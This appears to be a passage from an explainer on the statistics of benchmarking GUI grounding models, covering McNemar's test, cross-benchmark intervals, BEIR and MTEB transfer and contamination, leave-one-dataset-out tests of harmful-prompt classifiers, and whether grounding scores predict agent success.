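Both calculations treat the items as independent, but a model's results on items from the same application tend to be correlated. If items come in groups of m, with correlation r within each group, the margin grows by a factor of about √(1 + (m − 1) × r). OSWorld, the source of OSWorld-G's screenshots, covers nine applications, which would mean about 63 items each. Even a correlation of 0.05 would then double the margin, to about 8 points. An evaluator can allow for this by resampling whole applications instead of single items, though nine applications give only a rough estimate.

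### Comparing two models on the same items

The smaller JEDI-3B answered 287 OSWorld-G items correctly, or 50.9%. Its interval of 46.8% to 55.0% overlaps JEDI-7B's, but this doesn't mean the two models are equally good. They answered the same items, so an evaluator can compare them item by item.

McNemar's test compares two models using only the items on which they disagree. If the models are equally good, each should be right on about half of those items. The published totals don't include the number of disagreements, so the table uses an invented split that fits the totals.

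| | JEDI-3B right | JEDI-3B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| JEDI-7B right | 243 | 62 |
| JEDI-7B wrong | 44 | 215 |

With b = 62 and c = 44, the test statistic is:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 17² / 106 = 2.7

If the models were equally good, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time and a value of 2.7 or more about 10% of the time, so this split is weak evidence of a difference. If the models had disagreed on only 42 items and JEDI-7B had won 30 of them, its lead would still be 18 items, but the statistic would be 6.9, and a value that high would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Two published scores are therefore not enough for the test, and evaluators should release the result for every item.

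The same test can compare one model under two conditions, such as original and reworded instructions. In GUI-Perturbed, Wang and colleagues applied it to 390 matched pairs and used an exact binomial calculation when fewer than 25 results had changed. For example, if one condition does better in 9 of 11 changed results, the exact probability of a split at least that uneven by chance is 6.5%.

Running many tests makes false alarms likely. If twelve changes make no difference, independent tests of them still have a 46% chance of producing at least one result below the 5% threshold. Even a very convincing result applies only to items like those in the benchmark.

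### Five benchmarks as a sample of domains

In a table, Feizi and colleagues compare JEDI-7B's scores on five GUI benchmarks with those of OS-Atlas-7B and GUI-Actor-7B, two other grounding models of about the same size.

| Benchmark | JEDI-7B | OS-Atlas-7B | JEDI-7B's lead | GUI-Actor-7B | JEDI-7B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 39.5 | 18.9 | 20.6 | 44.6 | −5.1 |
| OSWorld-G | 54.1 | 27.7 | 26.4 | 47.0 | 7.1 |
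| MMBench-GUI | 70.4 | 41.4 | 29.0 | 70.9 | −0.5 |
| ScreenSpot-v2 | 91.7 | 85.1 | 6.6 | 92.1 | −0.4 |
| UI-Vision | 24.8 | 9.0 | 15.8 | 21.9 | 2.9 |
| Mean | 56.1 | 36.4 | 19.7 | 55.3 | 0.8 |

JEDI-7B's five scores have a standard deviation of 26 points. If the benchmarks were a random sample of domains, the 95% interval for the model's mean score across all domains would be:

56.1 ± 2.776 × 26.1 / √5 = 56.1 ± 32.4

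The multiplier is larger than 1.96 because five scores give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The interval runs from 24% to 89%. Adding items to the same five benchmarks would hardly narrow it, because nearly all the variation is between benchmarks. With a standard deviation of 26, reducing the margin to 5 points would require more than 100 benchmarks.

The five benchmarks are not a random sample, however, because nobody has a list of all domains to draw from. Feizi and colleagues chose them to cover desktop, mobile and web screens. Builders also design benchmarks in response to earlier ones. Xie and colleagues built OSWorld-G partly because recent models were already scoring about 90% on ScreenSpot-v2. The set therefore mixes a nearly solved test with some that their builders made hard on purpose, and the mean depends on which benchmarks are included. JEDI-7B's mean falls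 to 47.2 without ScreenSpot-v2 and rises to 63.9 without UI-Vision.

All five benchmarks also use still screenshots, mostly of publicly available software. A hospital's internal records system could be harder or easier than any of them, so the interval of 32 points either way is not a forecast for it. The interval shows how imprecisely five scores would estimate the average, even under ideal sampling.

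Comparing models benchmark by benchmark is more informative, because a hard benchmark lowers both models' scores. JEDI-7B beats OS-Atlas-7B on all five. Applying the same calculation to its leads gives a mean lead of 19.7 ± 11.1 points, a much narrower interval than the one for JEDI-7B's own mean score. It is therefore much safer to claim that JEDI-7B is the better model on tests of this kind than to claim that it finds 56% of targets on new software.

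JEDI-7B's average lead over GUI-Actor-7B is much smaller, at 0.8 ± 5.6 points, and it scores higher on only two of the five benchmarks. Its largest lead is on OSWorld-G, whose screens come from the same environment as some of JEDI-7B's training data. On the other four, GUI-Actor-7B is ahead by an average of 0.8 points.

Five benchmarks are also too few for a simple count of wins to be convincing. If two models were equally good, one of them would still win on all five about 6% of the time. With six benchmarks, the figure falls to about 3%.

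### What BEIR found in text retrieval

Researchers in text retrieval, the task of finding documents relevant to a query, have tested transfer on more datasets. Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021) assembled 18 datasets in *BEIR*, covering nine kinds of task, including biomedical search, fact checking and finding duplicate questions. Most of the ten systems they compared had trained on MS MARCO, a large set of questions and short search queries. Their baseline was BM25, a formula that ranks documents by matching keywords and needs no training.

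The scores in the table are nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. The last column gives the average difference from BM25 on the 18 transfer datasets.

| System | MS MARCO | Compared with BM25 on transfer |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.228 | |
| DeepCT | 0.296 | −27.9% |
| docT5query | 0.338 | +1.6% |
| SPARTA | 0.351 | −20.3% |
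| ANCE | 0.388 | −7.4% |
| ColBERT | 0.401 | +2.5% |
| TAS-B | 0.408 | −2.8% |
| BM25 with a neural re-ranker | 0.413 | +11% |

Every neural system in the table beat BM25 on MS MARCO, but four of the seven did worse than BM25 on average across the other datasets. The re-ranker, which reorders BM25's top 100 results, did best and beat BM25 on 16 of the 18 datasets. Someone who had tested it only on the remaining two, both of which involve arguments, would have concluded that it transfers badly.

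Thakur and colleagues conclude that performance on the training domain cannot predict transfer. That holds for the comparison with BM25 but is too strong for the neural systems. Across the seven in the table, the correlation between the two columns is about 0.77. Seven systems are too few for a precise estimate, but the result resembles the trend behind effective robustness, in which models that do better on the source usually do better on the target.

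BEIR's builders aimed for variety and selected popular tasks that existing systems had not solved, so it isn't a random sample of retrieval tasks either. Some of the labels also favoured keyword matching, because annotators had judged only documents that earlier search systems had found, and the scoring counted all others as irrelevant. To measure this effect, Thakur and colleagues labelled 980 missing query-document pairs in TREC-COVID, a dataset about COVID-19 research. ANCE's score rose from 0.654 to 0.735, while BM25's rose only from 0.656 to 0.668. Incomplete labels can therefore change which system wins on a dataset.

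BEIR has since lost much of its value as a zero-shot test. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports that researchers now routinely train on BEIR datasets. *ZeroGR* (2025) attributes part of its own system's deficit on BEIR to this practice. Its developers have an interest in that explanation, but it is consistent with the 2026 report. *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks* (2025) adds that several BEIR tasks, such as predicting citations, are not strictly retrieval, which limits the general conclusions that BEIR results can support.

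Many BEIR tasks are now part of MTEB, a larger benchmark for models that turn text into embeddings. Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining MTEB*, describe a zero-shot score that its maintainers show beside each model's results:

z = 1 − n_train / n_total

Here n_total is the number of datasets in the benchmark and n_train is the number the model trained on. The highest-ranked models on the older English version had trained on some of the benchmark's tasks. At first, the leaderboard showed only models with a score of 100% or with unknown training data. Users objected that this hid strong models whose developers had been honest about their training data, while models whose developers disclosed nothing stayed visible. Chung and colleagues then replaced the filter with a more detailed display.

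The score counts datasets without measuring how much each one helped. If we count UI-Vision as part of its training data, GroundNext-7B would still have a zero-shot score of 80% on the five GUI benchmarks, even though UI-Vision accounts for nearly all of its lead over its closest rivals.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Researchers with several datasets can train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each dataset. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used this leave-one-dataset-out design to test classifiers that detect harmful prompts from the internal activations of language models. The 18 datasets contained harmful and harmless prompts from many sources.

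Fomin measured AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. When training and test items came from the same datasets, AUC was at least 0.996 for all four language models. Leaving whole datasets out of training lowered it by 8.0 to 16.5 points. Many of the datasets contained only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a classifier could do well in the first test by recognising which dataset a prompt came from.

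Part of that drop may come from how Fomin combined the results. Each left-out dataset is scored by a different classifier, and a score of 0.6 from one may not mean the same as 0.6 from another. Pooling the scores can then lower AUC even if every classifier ranks the examples in its left-out dataset well. But accuracy on single datasets also fell, by 1 to 25 points on the six that had their own test splits, so pooling cannot explain the whole drop.

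Other studies disagree about how badly such classifiers transfer. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports accuracy above 98% on familiar data and drops of 15 to 99 points on unfamiliar data. In *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), classifiers trained on one dataset transferred relatively well to three others, though they raised many false alarms. The choice of datasets could explain much of the disagreement. Fomin warns that holding out one dataset for testing understates the transfer problem when the datasets were made in similar ways, and can understate or overstate it when they don't resemble real use.

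The number of datasets also limits what a study can establish. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tested whether adding a short instruction after each prompt makes harmful prompts easier to detect. The instruction helped in 22 of 27 comparisons across nine datasets and three language models. They treat this as strong evidence of a consistent benefit, but each dataset appears three times, once for each model, so the evidence is weaker than 27 independent comparisons would provide. They report results for each dataset because large gains and losses can cancel out in an average.

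A similar design could provide many more domains for GUI grounding. A developer could divide GroundCUA's 87 applications into ten groups, train ten models that each leave out one group, and score each application with the model that left it out. If those scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin for their mean would be about 4 points, compared with 32 for the five benchmarks. The result would apply only to open-source desktop software like GroundCUA's, but it would show which applications are hardest for a model that hasn't trained on them.

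### Do grounding scores predict how well an agent works?

People mostly want grounding models for software agents that complete tasks, which also requires planning, checking progress and recovering from mistakes. In Xie and colleagues' tests, JEDI-7B raised a GPT-4o agent's success rate on OSWorld from 5.0% to 27.0% with a limit of 100 steps, and to 22.7% with a limit of 15.

This is good evidence that grounding had been limiting GPT-4o, which fits its score of 0.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro. It is weaker evidence about the value of improving a grounding model that already works moderately well. With JEDI-3B, the agent completed 22.4% of tasks in 15 steps, almost the same as with JEDI-7B, although JEDI-3B scores about 3 points lower on OSWorld-G.

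Feizi and colleagues' results with a stronger planner, OpenAI's o3, support the same conclusion. Their GroundNext-3B scores about 10 points higher than JEDI-7B on both OSWorld-G and ScreenSpot-Pro. On 361 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, the agent with GroundNext-3B completed 50.6% and the one with JEDI-7B completed 51.0%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 5 points, so either model could have a small advantage, but the 10-point lead in grounding didn't produce a similar lead in completed tasks.

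A grounding score also doesn't measure how accurately an agent clicks during ordinary tasks. If a task needed ten correct clicks and each had a 54% chance of success, an agent would complete it only 0.2% of the time. Agents with JEDI-7B do far better, probably because many clicks in ordinary tasks are easier than OSWorld-G's items and an agent can often retry after a miss.

Zhang and colleagues made the most direct comparison by having GPT-5.4 plan every step and changing only the model that turned its instructions into actions. The table also includes each model's score on their own benchmark, CUActSpot.

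| Grounding model | ScreenSpot-Pro | CUActSpot | OSWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Instruct | 71.1% | 15.4% | 37.7% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 65.8% | 15.3% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.5% | 63.6% | 44.1% |
| Phi-Ground-Any-4B | 26.3% | 44.4% | 42.4% |

The two models with the highest ScreenSpot-Pro scores produced the weakest agents. CUActSpot scores track the OSWorld results much more closely, perhaps because office work often involves selecting text, dragging objects and editing tables, while ScreenSpot-Pro tests only clicks.

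Four models are not enough to show that CUActSpot predicts agent performance in general. The largest difference between the agents is 6.4 points, which is within the margin of error of about 7 points for an unpaired comparison of two agents, if each attempted all 369 OSWorld tasks. McNemar's test on the individual tasks would be more sensitive. GPT-5.4 may also have had an advantage as the grounding model because it was following instructions it had written itself. CUActSpot has only 206 items and a margin of error of about 7 points, so it can separate Phi-Ground-Any-4B from MAI-UI-8B but not two models with similar scores.

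Zhang and colleagues also noticed that the best models on CUActSpot tend to come from developers who report OSWorld results. They suspect a statistical bias, since developers who want to build agents also collect more varied training data. If so, high scores on the two benchmarks could share a cause, and training a model to do well on CUActSpot might not improve an agent.

### Why failures of small models may not apply to frontier systems

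Frontier agents now perform far better than the systems in most grounding studies. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) reports that these agents had exceeded 85% on OSWorld-Verified by July 2026. In OSWorld's original evaluation, the best model completed 12.24% of tasks and people completed 72.36%. The comparison with people is approximate because the human figure comes from the original version of the benchmark.

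An agent that completes 85% of these tasks must be able to find most of the elements they require. This success rate does not measure its grounding accuracy, because the agent may have missed some clicks and recovered, or used keyboard shortcuts instead of clicking. Pillai and colleagues also point out that an agent can pass a task despite misunderstanding the screen, if the mistake doesn't affect the outcome.

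Their own benchmark tests that understanding separately. In one part, models from eight families had to identify an action from screenshots taken before and after it. The best F1 score (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms) was 0.96 for clicks but only 0.76 for drags. When models recognised a drag, they generally located it well, so their main difficulty was recognising the action.

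Success on OSWorld-Verified doesn't necessarily extend to longer tasks. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours, and the best agent that Pillai and colleagues list completed 20.6% of them. The reported failures include forgotten requirements and skipped checks, so the low score doesn't necessarily reflect poor grounding.

The sampling problem applies to models as well as domains. GUI-Perturbed reports large drops on relational instructions for three 7-billion-parameter models, but all three are built on the same base, so they are closer to one example than to three independent ones. They also don't represent frontier systems, which differ in size, training and the ability to inspect a screen more than once. One of the three, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, completes about 27% of OSWorld tasks, and a frontier agent may correctly follow relational instructions that this model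 gets wrong.

Assuming that frontier systems have no grounding problems would be just as risky. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, on nearly 200 tasks. In the office tasks, its largest source of error was choosing the wrong place or path for an action, and it failed much more often on complex actions such as drags than on simple clicks. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so these failure rates may be out of date too. An evaluator can test whether a current system has the small models' weakness by running it on GUI-Perturbed's direct and relational instructions and applying McNemar's test to the results.
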